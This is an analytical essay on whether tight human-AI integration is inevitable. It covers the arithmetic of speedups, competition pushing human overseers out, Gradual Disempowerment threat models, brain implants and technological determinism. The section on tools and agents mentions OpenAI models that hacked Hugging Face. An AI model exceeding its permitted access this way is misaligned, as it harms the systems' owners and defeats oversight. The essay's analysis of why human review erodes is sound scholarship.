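Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25 to 35 percent of software work. If the share is 30 percent, doubling the speed of coding raises total output by only about 18 percent. Even instant coding would raise it by no more than 43 percent, because planning, testing and review would take as long as before.

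Firms can also mistake activity for value. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports increases in output per employee at Anthropic of 5.1 times for code changes, 3.1 times for contracts and only 1.7 times for sales deals, which bring in money. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed in its survey of AI users for a similar reason.

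A firm may gain while some workers lose. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and the share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory found no relative increase in unemployment among American workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude. The harm to workers could be small so far, or it could fall mostly on people whom companies never hire.

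How AI's economic gains are split between workers and owners of capital depends heavily on whether AI assists with a task or takes it over. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, fully automating a task moves all its wages from labor to capital. In their most extreme scenario, which they don't offer as a forecast, AI raises US output in 2030 by 32.4 percent while labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). At those figures, total wages would be almost exactly the same as without AI, and owners of capital would receive the entire gain.

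An AI vendor may profit even if its customer doesn't. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. OpenAI is its own supplier, but an outside customer with the same usage would pay its vendor $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, whether or not the research improved.

### What competition rewards

Competition rewards profit, and better performance raises profit only if it is worth more than it costs. Suppose a clinic pays a doctor $100 an hour to read 10 scans an hour, or $10 per scan. A program that costs $25 an hour and raises this to 12 scans makes the doctor 20 percent faster but each scan about 4 percent more expensive. A rival clinic without the program can read scans for less unless the program's price falls to $20 an hour or below.

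Buyers also have to be able to recognize good performance. An insurer sees at once how many scans a clinic reads and what it charges, but may not learn of a missed tumor for years. A tightly coupled system that reads more scans but misses slightly more tumors could therefore win the contract, even though finding tumors matters more than reading scans quickly. Regulators or insurers could change this by checking a sample of old scans and paying for accuracy.

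Tight coupling can also spread without improving performance, as long as people believe that it does. The programmers who were 19 percent slower with AI would have recommended it to their employers as a time-saver. Workers also hear that they will fall behind if they don't use AI. Urwin (2026), in *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*, tells technology workers to become skilled with AI or risk becoming replaceable. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Competition should eventually expose a mistaken belief in AI's benefits, but that could take years if all the competitors share it.

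Competition will probably spread AI where it improves results at a reasonable price, and falling prices and better models are making such cases more common. It is much less clear that competition favors the tightest coupling. A firm whose staff give agents whole tasks and review the results once a day might beat a rival whose staff work alongside AI minute by minute.

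## Why the same pressure may remove the human

A firm that reviews its agents' work once a day could save more time by not reviewing it at all. If competition is strong enough to push people and AI together, it may also push people out once they become the slowest or least accurate part of the system, making tight coupling a stage on the way to replacement.

### Tools and agents

The essayist Gwern made this argument years before ChatGPT in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to a proposal for keeping AI safe. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, then known for evaluating charities, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Since the calculation is the same, people could perhaps have nearly all the benefits of AI while still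 approving every action.

Gwern expects tools to lose for two reasons, one of which is economic. People want to be taken to their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. Human approval also takes time. If the person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the trading speed, and a rival that needs no approval doesn't have this limit. As the program improves, it may even be profitable to replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper.

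The other reason is that acting helps an AI learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard question. For example, a program that can order a second scan from another angle should diagnose better than one that must judge the image it is given. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. But this compares only what the two can achieve and leaves out the harm that acting makes possible. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face could do so because they could act. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to remain.

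*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the example of cleaning. A worker with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm cleans a room faster, but still has to be in the room. A robot that needs no worker removes this limit, because a factory can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. The human cleaner therefore limits how many tasks can be done at the same time, whereas Gwern's overseer limits the speed of a single task.

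Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and to replace them in almost every job in the long run. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. Their cleaning example is still useful because it shows why a robot that cleans as well as a person, at a similar price, would spread quickly. It doesn't show when such a robot will exist, and they generalize from it to nearly all jobs rather quickly. Unlike in cleaning, the result of some work, such as comforting a patient, may depend on whether a person does it. They separately argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it decides.

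### The slowest step

The arithmetic that limits the gain from faster coding also applies to the person in a joint system. Suppose that a person has to do a share h of a job, measured in working time, and that AI does the rest s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

A doctor working alone might need ten minutes to read a scan, two for the final judgment and eight for everything else, so h is 0.2. If a program does everything else ten times as fast, the total falls to 2.8 minutes, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even with an infinitely fast program, the doctor would still need two minutes for the judgment, so the speedup can't exceed 5 times.

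Now suppose that the program could also make the final judgment, at the same speed as the rest of its work. Removing the doctor would multiply the speed by a further 1 + h(s − 1):

| Speed of the program | Time per scan with the doctor | Time per scan without the doctor | Gain from removing the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 minutes | 1 minute | 2.8 times |
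| 100 times | 2.08 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 20.8 times |

The doctor takes two minutes in every row. Removing the doctor saves a sixth of the total time with the slowest program, which a hospital might not think worth the trouble, but 96 percent with the fastest. The reward for cutting h therefore grows as the AI gets faster, even if the doctor works as well as ever.

The formula assumes that the doctor and the program take turns. If the program prepares the next scan while the doctor judges this one, the hospital can get closer to the fivefold limit even with a slower program. To pass that limit, it would have to hire more doctors or have the doctor check fewer scans. If the doctor checked one scan in ten, the average time per scan would fall to about 1.2 minutes with the program that works ten times as fast. The hospital would still employ a doctor, but nine patients in ten would get a report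 that no doctor had seen. Firms may well take this route more often than they dismiss everyone at once.

Accuracy matters more than speed in much medical work, so the hospital also has to compare the check's value with its cost. At $100 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time cost $3.33. If the doctor catches one serious mistake in every 1,000 scans, the check pays for itself when a mistake costs more than about $3,300, as a missed tumor surely does. If a better program leaves only one mistake in 100,000 scans for the doctor to catch, a mistake has to cost more than about $330,000. Better AI therefore makes the check less useful, as well as slower relative to the rest of the work. The check could still be worth keeping for a very long time where one mistake can cost billions, as at a nuclear plant.

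Scientists already report that their work piles up at the steps AI has not sped up. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The formula would lead us to expect this, except that much of the time testing takes is not human time. Cells grow at their own pace, and a clinical trial has to wait to see whether patients recover. A laboratory that dismissed its scientists would still have to wait. Competition therefore favors removing people only to the extent that they are the cause of the delay.

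### Chess and mathematics

Chess has already gone through the whole sequence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and players soon took up "advanced chess", in which each side is a person with a computer. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the computer did most of the playing, and even people who weren't grandmasters contributed a lot by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human errors that the opposing computer could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

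The partnership therefore outlasted Deep Blue's victory by about ten years, the low end of Licklider's range. People were dropped mainly because their choices began to make the moves worse, rather than because they were slow. This fits the experiments in which pairs did worse than a stronger AI alone. The coupling loosened before it ended, as people went from contributing to every move, to contributing to a few, to contributing only in the days before the game. But chess is unusually easy to hand over to a program, because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and the program can practice on millions of games. Gwern's history is a short summary and gives no tournament statistics.

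Mathematics in 2026 is harder to interpret. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours in September. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. Ten weeks later, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy help from AI, that the same thing can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The later theorem is stronger, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force.

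It is also unclear how much the agents did on their own. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies seeing that work. In other cases, people joined after an AI had produced a result. For example, an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, and two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened the proof for *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026).

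In these cases, experts still improved on what AI had found, so mathematics may be roughly where chess was in the early 2000s. But nobody has tried the same open problem with and without mathematicians, so how much they added is unknown. The human share of the work could fall faster in mathematics than in medicine or biology, because a computer can check a formal proof in place of a human referee, and there are no experiments that have to wait for cells to grow. People would still have to decide which theorems are worth having, at least as long as part of the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it.

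### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future if firms, governments and media companies all cut the human share of their work. According to the paper, this could happen without any AI rebelling or any sudden leap in AI ability.

Their argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending, which people fund largely from their wages, makes up about 70 percent. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn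 money, and because the customer has earned some.

If AI does the work, people lose the protection that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too. A strike has little force when the employer can manage without the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Where a market already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Losses in one area then spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits lobbying against laws that would protect the remaining workers.

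Kulveit and colleagues describe several incentives that would lead companies to replace people with AI. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that don't. A trained AI can be copied for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and social security for people, but few such rules apply to AI. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so fewer people can compete with AI and the expectation is more likely to come true. The fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires would fit this last pattern, though one AI company is weak evidence about employers in general.

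The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford food or housing because AI systems could use the land and energy more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. In their view, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers' companies face the same pressure.

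The most doubtful step is the one from being needed to having influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments pay them pensions. Barnett and colleagues' company has similarly argued that rich people would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if money controlled politics. But states that live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work have often neglected those citizens, although Qatar is a well-known exception. Pensions and progressive taxes arose in economies that needed workers, so they are weak evidence about one that doesn't. The oil states come closer to that case, but they still need some workers, soldiers and police, whom AI might replace too.

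### Work that people want people to do

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that the demand for replacement creates a "countermarket", in which people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive. These people outnumber the firms trying to automate, so developers who sell to workers can learn faster from their customers. Drago compares the tools to solar power, which was too expensive at first and relied on subsidies until growing production brought the price down. He thinks the effort has to begin soon, because people who have already lost their incomes can't buy tools. He has a commercial interest as the co-founder of a company that develops AI for individual users.

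The demand is probably real, but it doesn't guarantee a product that works. A better tool raises s but leaves h unchanged, so the worker gets closer to the fivefold limit while the limit stays the same. Human working time is a component whose cost stays the same however much the rest improves, and solar panels had no such component. Drago concedes that assistive AI may not stay competitive on every task forever.

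His most promising idea avoids the limit. Each person would have an AI that learns from that person's data, knows things about their work that nobody has written down, and competes on their behalf. The person would then earn money much as a landlord does, by owning something productive, without having to work. This could ease the loss of income that worries Kulveit and colleagues, and it might preserve some of people's economic influence, but it wouldn't keep them in the joint system. The idea also relies on the person's knowledge staying scarce, which would become less likely as other AI systems learned the same things.

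Drago also quotes Barnett's early 2025 estimate of a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance that they will within a century. Barnett's company expects government transfers, investments and charity to make up the difference. Drago answers that this would leave most people depending on the generosity of those who control the AI. The two sides disagree less about what competition does to wages than about whether people can safely live without wages.

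Some work should survive because the customer is paying for the human. Computers have been far better at chess than grandmasters for years, but people still watch grandmasters play. Many patients may likewise prefer to hear bad news from a doctor, even if a program found the tumor. In such jobs, cutting h removes what the customer is buying. These jobs don't necessarily involve working closely with AI, though. A grandmaster who consults a computer during a tournament game is cheating, so the market for human chess depends on keeping players and computers apart during games.

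The law can also keep a person in the loop, however slow that person is. A rule that a doctor must sign every report keeps a hospital from removing the doctor, but not from cutting the doctor's review from two minutes to two seconds. Gwern saw signs of this in the American drone program, where operational pressure seemed to be turning human overseers into rubber stamps.

### Merging to keep up

Ball and the founders of two brain-interface companies, Altman and Elon Musk, think people may have to join with machines instead of working beside them. In Hyperdimensional, Ball calls augmenting the brain "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with what AI produces. He imagines each person running the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. A device might one day read the essay someone has in mind, including connections the person has not consciously noticed,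 and have an AI research and write it within seconds. Altman, by contrast, wanted a merge mainly to prevent a conflict between two species. He has lately emphasized tools that help people, and The Nation (2026) contrasts his promise to "augment and elevate people" with his 2017 essay.

Ball expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't. Even if he is right, merged people would also have to compete with AI that has no human part. In advanced chess, for example, a person with a computer could still easily beat a person without one in 2010, but by then the person was adding little to the computer's play during the game. Competition between people could therefore force everyone to merge, and machines could still end up working alone.

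A merge would last longer if the human part contributed something that the AI couldn't get elsewhere. Ball suggests tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, and which a brain interface might pick up. But an AI that has learned this knowledge from someone's brain may be able to keep using it after the person disconnects. So the human would have to contribute something that is constantly renewed, such as their current wishes.

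### Brain interfaces in 2026

Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to insert fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge* (2026), a cover story in LIFE magazine, profiles the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Before his operation in January 2024, he moved a cursor by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant reads the movements he intends, and AI helps decode them. It doesn't give him an AI's knowledge or ideas, so the article goes too far when it describes the implant as a way to have AI fused into his brain.

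In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had already taken part in the company's studies. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental.

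Engineers measure these interfaces in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. People with working hands use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In October, Neuralink announced a cursor record of 11.32 bits per second (ETV Bharat, 2026). ETV Bharat also reported that the company had trained a decoding model on more than 50,000 hours of use, and that some users now spend ten minutes a week recalibrating their implants instead of ten minutes a day.

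Other implants decode speech or typing. A participant in one of Neuralink's trials produced 75 words per minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 percent, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a paralyzed participant in a separate academic study typed 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6 percent of words. An implant from the University of California, Davis, has been reliable enough for a man with ALS to use it at home for nearly two years and work full time. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports its accuracy as 99 percent.

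Altman's company, Merge Labs, is at an earlier stage. It started with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes it as a research lab that aims to reach the brain at "much higher bandwidth" by combining biology, devices and AI, but gives no data rate or product date. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that, after Neuralink's second operation, Musk predicted its implants would beat the existing bandwidth record by orders of magnitude within years.

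### Ten bits per second

A faster implant helps only if the brain has more to send. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which found that people produce about 10 bits per second across a wide range of activities. The figure measures how quickly a person makes the choices that determine a task's outcome. In typing, this includes the choice of key but not small differences in the finger's path, because those don't change the text.

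The speech implant produces 75 words per minute, which is 7.5 characters per second at six characters per word, including the space. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the implant's output is roughly 7.5 bits per second. Ordinary conversation, at perhaps 150 words per minute, carries about 15 bits per second. Zheng and Meister remark, half in jest, that a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually do about as well as a phone call.

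On this estimate, Neuralink's cursor record is already close to the human limit. That speed is an enormous gain for Arbaugh, who had only a mouth stick, but someone with working hands would gain almost nothing. Paradromics, a competitor, reports that its implant carries more than 200 bits per second in benchmark tests. A person who produces 10 bits per second would leave most of that capacity unused.

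The limit might not be absolute. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* notes that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks. Someone with an implant might learn to control several things at once. The estimates also measure people's output, so they don't show whether an implant that sends signals into the brain could improve thinking. Neither possibility has been demonstrated yet, and the case for merging with AI to keep up with it depends on at least one of them working.

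A faster connection would by itself save little of the doctor's two minutes. Suppose clicking and typing take up 10 of those 120 seconds and an implant makes them instantaneous. With the program that works ten times as fast, the time per scan falls by about 6 percent, from 168 seconds to 158. The doctor spends the other 110 seconds looking at the image and deciding, which a faster connection doesn't shorten.

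Supporters of merging can answer that each bit may come to accomplish more. Neuralink's engineers tried this in October, during 72 hours at the home of a participant who can't speak. The participant thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on the AI model Grok carries it out on the computer, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. The implant lets this participant start a long piece of work with a few words, as most other people can by talking to a phone. In both cases, the gain comes from the agent doing more of the task while the person does less. To keep people involved in the work at a machine's pace, an implant would have to speed up their judgment, whereas Neuralink's current trials are meant to restore speech and the control of devices.

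## What it means to call integration inevitable

Altman, Ball, and Barnett and colleagues all expect some form of the merge or of full automation, but they disagree about what anyone could do about it. "Inevitable" can stand for at least four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

### Four claims behind one word

Suppose someone predicts that hospitals will inevitably have a program mark each scan while the doctor is still looking at it.

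| What "inevitable" may mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| It will happen whatever anyone does. | Hospitals could have adopted the arrangement and stood to gain from it, but people's decisions prevented it. |
| It will happen unless many people coordinate. | Hospitals that hold back on their own keep their patients and staff, so the arrangement fails to spread even without a law or an agreement. |
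| It will happen sooner or later. | Nothing, unless the forecaster names a date. |
| It will happen in this particular form. | Hospitals with the same software and similar costs settle on different arrangements and keep them. |

A lasting rule that doctors must look first would count against the claim that the arrangement will come whatever anyone does. Someone who believes the claim can reply that the rule will be dropped one day, but that defends only the weaker claim that the arrangement will come sooner or later. The weaker claim can't be proved false unless it includes a date, as in "nine hospitals in ten by 2040", because its supporters can always say it will happen later.

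A law that succeeded in limiting tight coupling would be consistent with the claim that it will spread unless many people coordinate, because a law is a form of coordination. Many supporters of regulation accept this claim, since a hospital that could hold back alone without putting itself at a disadvantage would hardly need a law to protect it.

Barnett and colleagues make three of these claims in one essay. They write that humanity will develop the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", that bans only cause delay, and that the technologies will arrive "in roughly the same way". Even one would be hard to prove. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, explains in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require re-running history and getting the same inventions in roughly the same order. Since nobody can do that, both sides argue from patterns in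 the one history we have.

### Heilbroner's soft determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that human choices can barely alter, and that this development shapes society. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) examined these two claims separately. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists.

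Heilbroner believed that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and he offered three kinds of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead; for example, nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

He admitted that none of this was proof, and his explanation of why the order might be fixed is more persuasive than his evidence. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large, accurately made iron cylinders, and centuries later James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Many other industries also have to adapt their products to a new machine, which takes capital that societies accumulate slowly. Similarly, programs that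 read scans became possible only after digital images and fast chips were available.

Heilbroner was more cautious about the effect on society. A steam-powered factory needs supervisors and workers who come to one place and work while the machines run. But the Soviet Union had similar factories without capitalists, so he thought Marx should have written "industrial manager" rather than "industrial capitalist". Society also influences the machines. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where manufacturers first tried them, but succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James.

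If Heilbroner was right, the state of technology may determine that hospitals will have programs that read scans well and will need staff who can work with them, but not whether the doctor or the program looks first. He also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets and science had set off rapid technical change but the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, technology seems inevitable partly because public control over it is weak.

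### Dafoe on competition

Heilbroner set aside military technology. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who later led Google DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance, made military competition central in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He discussed its main ideas again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Dafoe distinguishes several kinds of determinism. In technological politics, people build their aims into physical things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Technological momentum comes from sunk costs, so a city that has spread out around the car can't easily become one for pedestrians. A third kind emphasizes unintended consequences, which can push societies in directions nobody chose. In all of these, people have considerable influence at the start, when they design the boulevard or decide where to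 put the suburb.

Dafoe's own theory is about selection through military and economic competition. Critics of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that this competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage from it. The first group must then adopt the technology or lose resources to its rival.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. By his account, Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannons to open the country to trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to learn Western industry. Japan's choice was real, but it lasted only until a stronger power ended it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin,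 adds that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. Economic pressure can work the same way. Britain kept small local power plants, which suited its traditions of local control, until they became too expensive around the Second World War.

*Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when competition among them is stronger, which supports Dafoe's mechanism. But if competitive pressure varies, people may be able to reduce it. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and that a globally coordinated humanity could limit its use of AI to where it was safe. His theory therefore supports the claim that a technology will spread unless many people coordinate, not that it will spread whatever they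 do.

The theory also helps explain why scholars disagree. Those who study individual decisions tend to conclude that people choose their technology, while those who study change over centuries tend to become determinists. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon without knowing why. Both groups could be right about hospitals, because a single department may be free to decide who looks at a scan first, while average practice across thousands of hospitals over 30 years follows costs. Still, hospitals usually face less pressure than armies, because most of their competitors have the same national regulator.

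### Is technology discovered or invented?

Barnett and colleagues argue that the "tech tree", in which each technology depends on earlier ones, is "discovered, not forged". Like Heilbroner, they cite simultaneous invention as evidence. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to produce aluminum. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

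William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases of simultaneous invention in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). But these lists can't show how common it is, because they leave out the inventions that only one person made. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 percent chance of being reinvented within a decade. If that chance stayed constant, someone would reinvent about a third of inventions within 50 years. The rate for a lost invention could be higher, since few people try to reinvent what they can look up.

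In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that turn out to be big, but not for other ideas. A program that can read scans is a big idea, so several companies would probably have developed one. How it shows its marks to the doctor is a smaller idea and may depend much more on who designed it.

Barnett and colleagues apply the pattern to AI by estimating that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Drago answers that AI arrived early because people made unprofitable choices. Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. These choices are good evidence that people can change when a technology arrives, but weaker evidence that they can prevent it, because cheaper computing would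 have made the same discoveries easier for someone else.

Barnett and colleagues also cite civilizations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a concept of zero and professional armies. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya had no carts either, even though they built raised roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but never had them pull carts.

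This refutes the claim that societies facing similar problems always adopt the same technologies, unless carts would have been useless in Mexico. But wheeled transport reached Mexico with the Spanish, who conquered the Aztecs within about two years. That fits Dafoe's theory better than the idea of a technology tree that every society discovers independently. Competition may spread a technology to people who would not have adopted it on their own.

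Clancy's essay *Are technologies inevitable* gives a more general reason to expect different paths. New technologies often combine old ones, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and inventors have explored them haphazardly. The few they find first may gain a lasting lead for accidental reasons. But Clancy notes that only a small share of possible technologies may be useful, and that inventors can survey the possibilities much better than biological evolution can. Societies might therefore develop similar technological capabilities but use them differently.

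### Bans, reactors and clones

A government might refuse to allow a technology even after it is discovered. Barnett and colleagues expect such refusals to fail whenever the technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the 15th and 16th centuries but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

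In each case, some governments tried to control a technology that people could obtain or use beyond their reach. None involved an agreement among all the main producers, so the examples are better evidence that restraint requires coordination than that it is impossible. There are also counterexamples, such as China, which kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries although foreigners had a strong incentive to learn it.

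Delay can also change the result. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, compares how Britain's colonies became independent. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay treats independence as inevitable in all three countries, but the way it happened still mattered greatly to the people who lived through it.

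Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether restraint can last than nuclear power or human cloning, both of which appear to have been lastingly restrained. They argue that no other weapon is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them. Nuclear power, by contrast, was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric power can replace it. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and they argue it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large competitive advantage.

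Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage and that any they don't develop offered too little. He is right about the thesis as Barnett and colleagues state it, but they could repair it by measuring the advantage before knowing whether people will adopt the technology. A forecaster would have to state how much better the technology is than its nearest substitute and by what date most competitors will adopt it. Nuclear weapons would then support the forecast that countries build decisive weapons. They also show how much people can still control afterward, because governments have cut their stockpiles since the Cold War and have not used the weapons in war since 1945.

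By this standard, tight coupling should be fairly easy to restrain. Its closest substitute uses the same program, but the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the program's marks. Experiments have not shown that tight coupling works much better than this, so it is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. AI as a whole has no such substitute, so a ban on AI would be much harder to maintain than a rule about when the marks appear.

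People can also speed up an alternative they prefer. Barnett and colleagues treat energy as easy to steer because it has substitutes, but Drago's example of subsidized solar power shows that people sometimes have to make the substitute competitive first. Dafoe supports similar efforts in AI safety but doubts that they are usually easy. Someone has to find two workable paths, predict the consequences of each, choose the better one, and do work on it that others would not have done anyway.

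Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Barnett and colleagues that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but its ability to coordinate can grow. He argued that a civilization that acted more deliberately could choose its own path of technological development. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labor worthless.

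Kulveit's reply is a good reason not to assume that the failures of 16th-century monarchs will be repeated, though it doesn't show that coordination will improve in time. AI might help. Dafoe imagines two parties whose AI delegates negotiate in a sealed environment and reveal only the final deal, so neither party gives away its secrets. But he warns that AI systems may have more trouble understanding each other than people do.

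### A game with two firms

A simple game shows how a technology can seem inevitable to every firm and still be preventable. Two firms decide whether to adopt tight coupling, and the invented numbers are their profits:

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Firm A adopts | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A earns 3 by adopting and 2 by holding back. If B adopts, A earns 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. A therefore earns 1 more by adopting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and earn 1 each, although they would each have earned 2 if neither had adopted. Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own decision.

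Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty p on any firm that adopts. If B holds back, A earns 3 − p by adopting and 2 by holding back. If B adopts, A earns 1 − p by adopting and 0 by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases whenever p is greater than 1. Both firms then hold back and earn 2, and neither pays the penalty, even though the technology and the firms' desire for profit have not changed.

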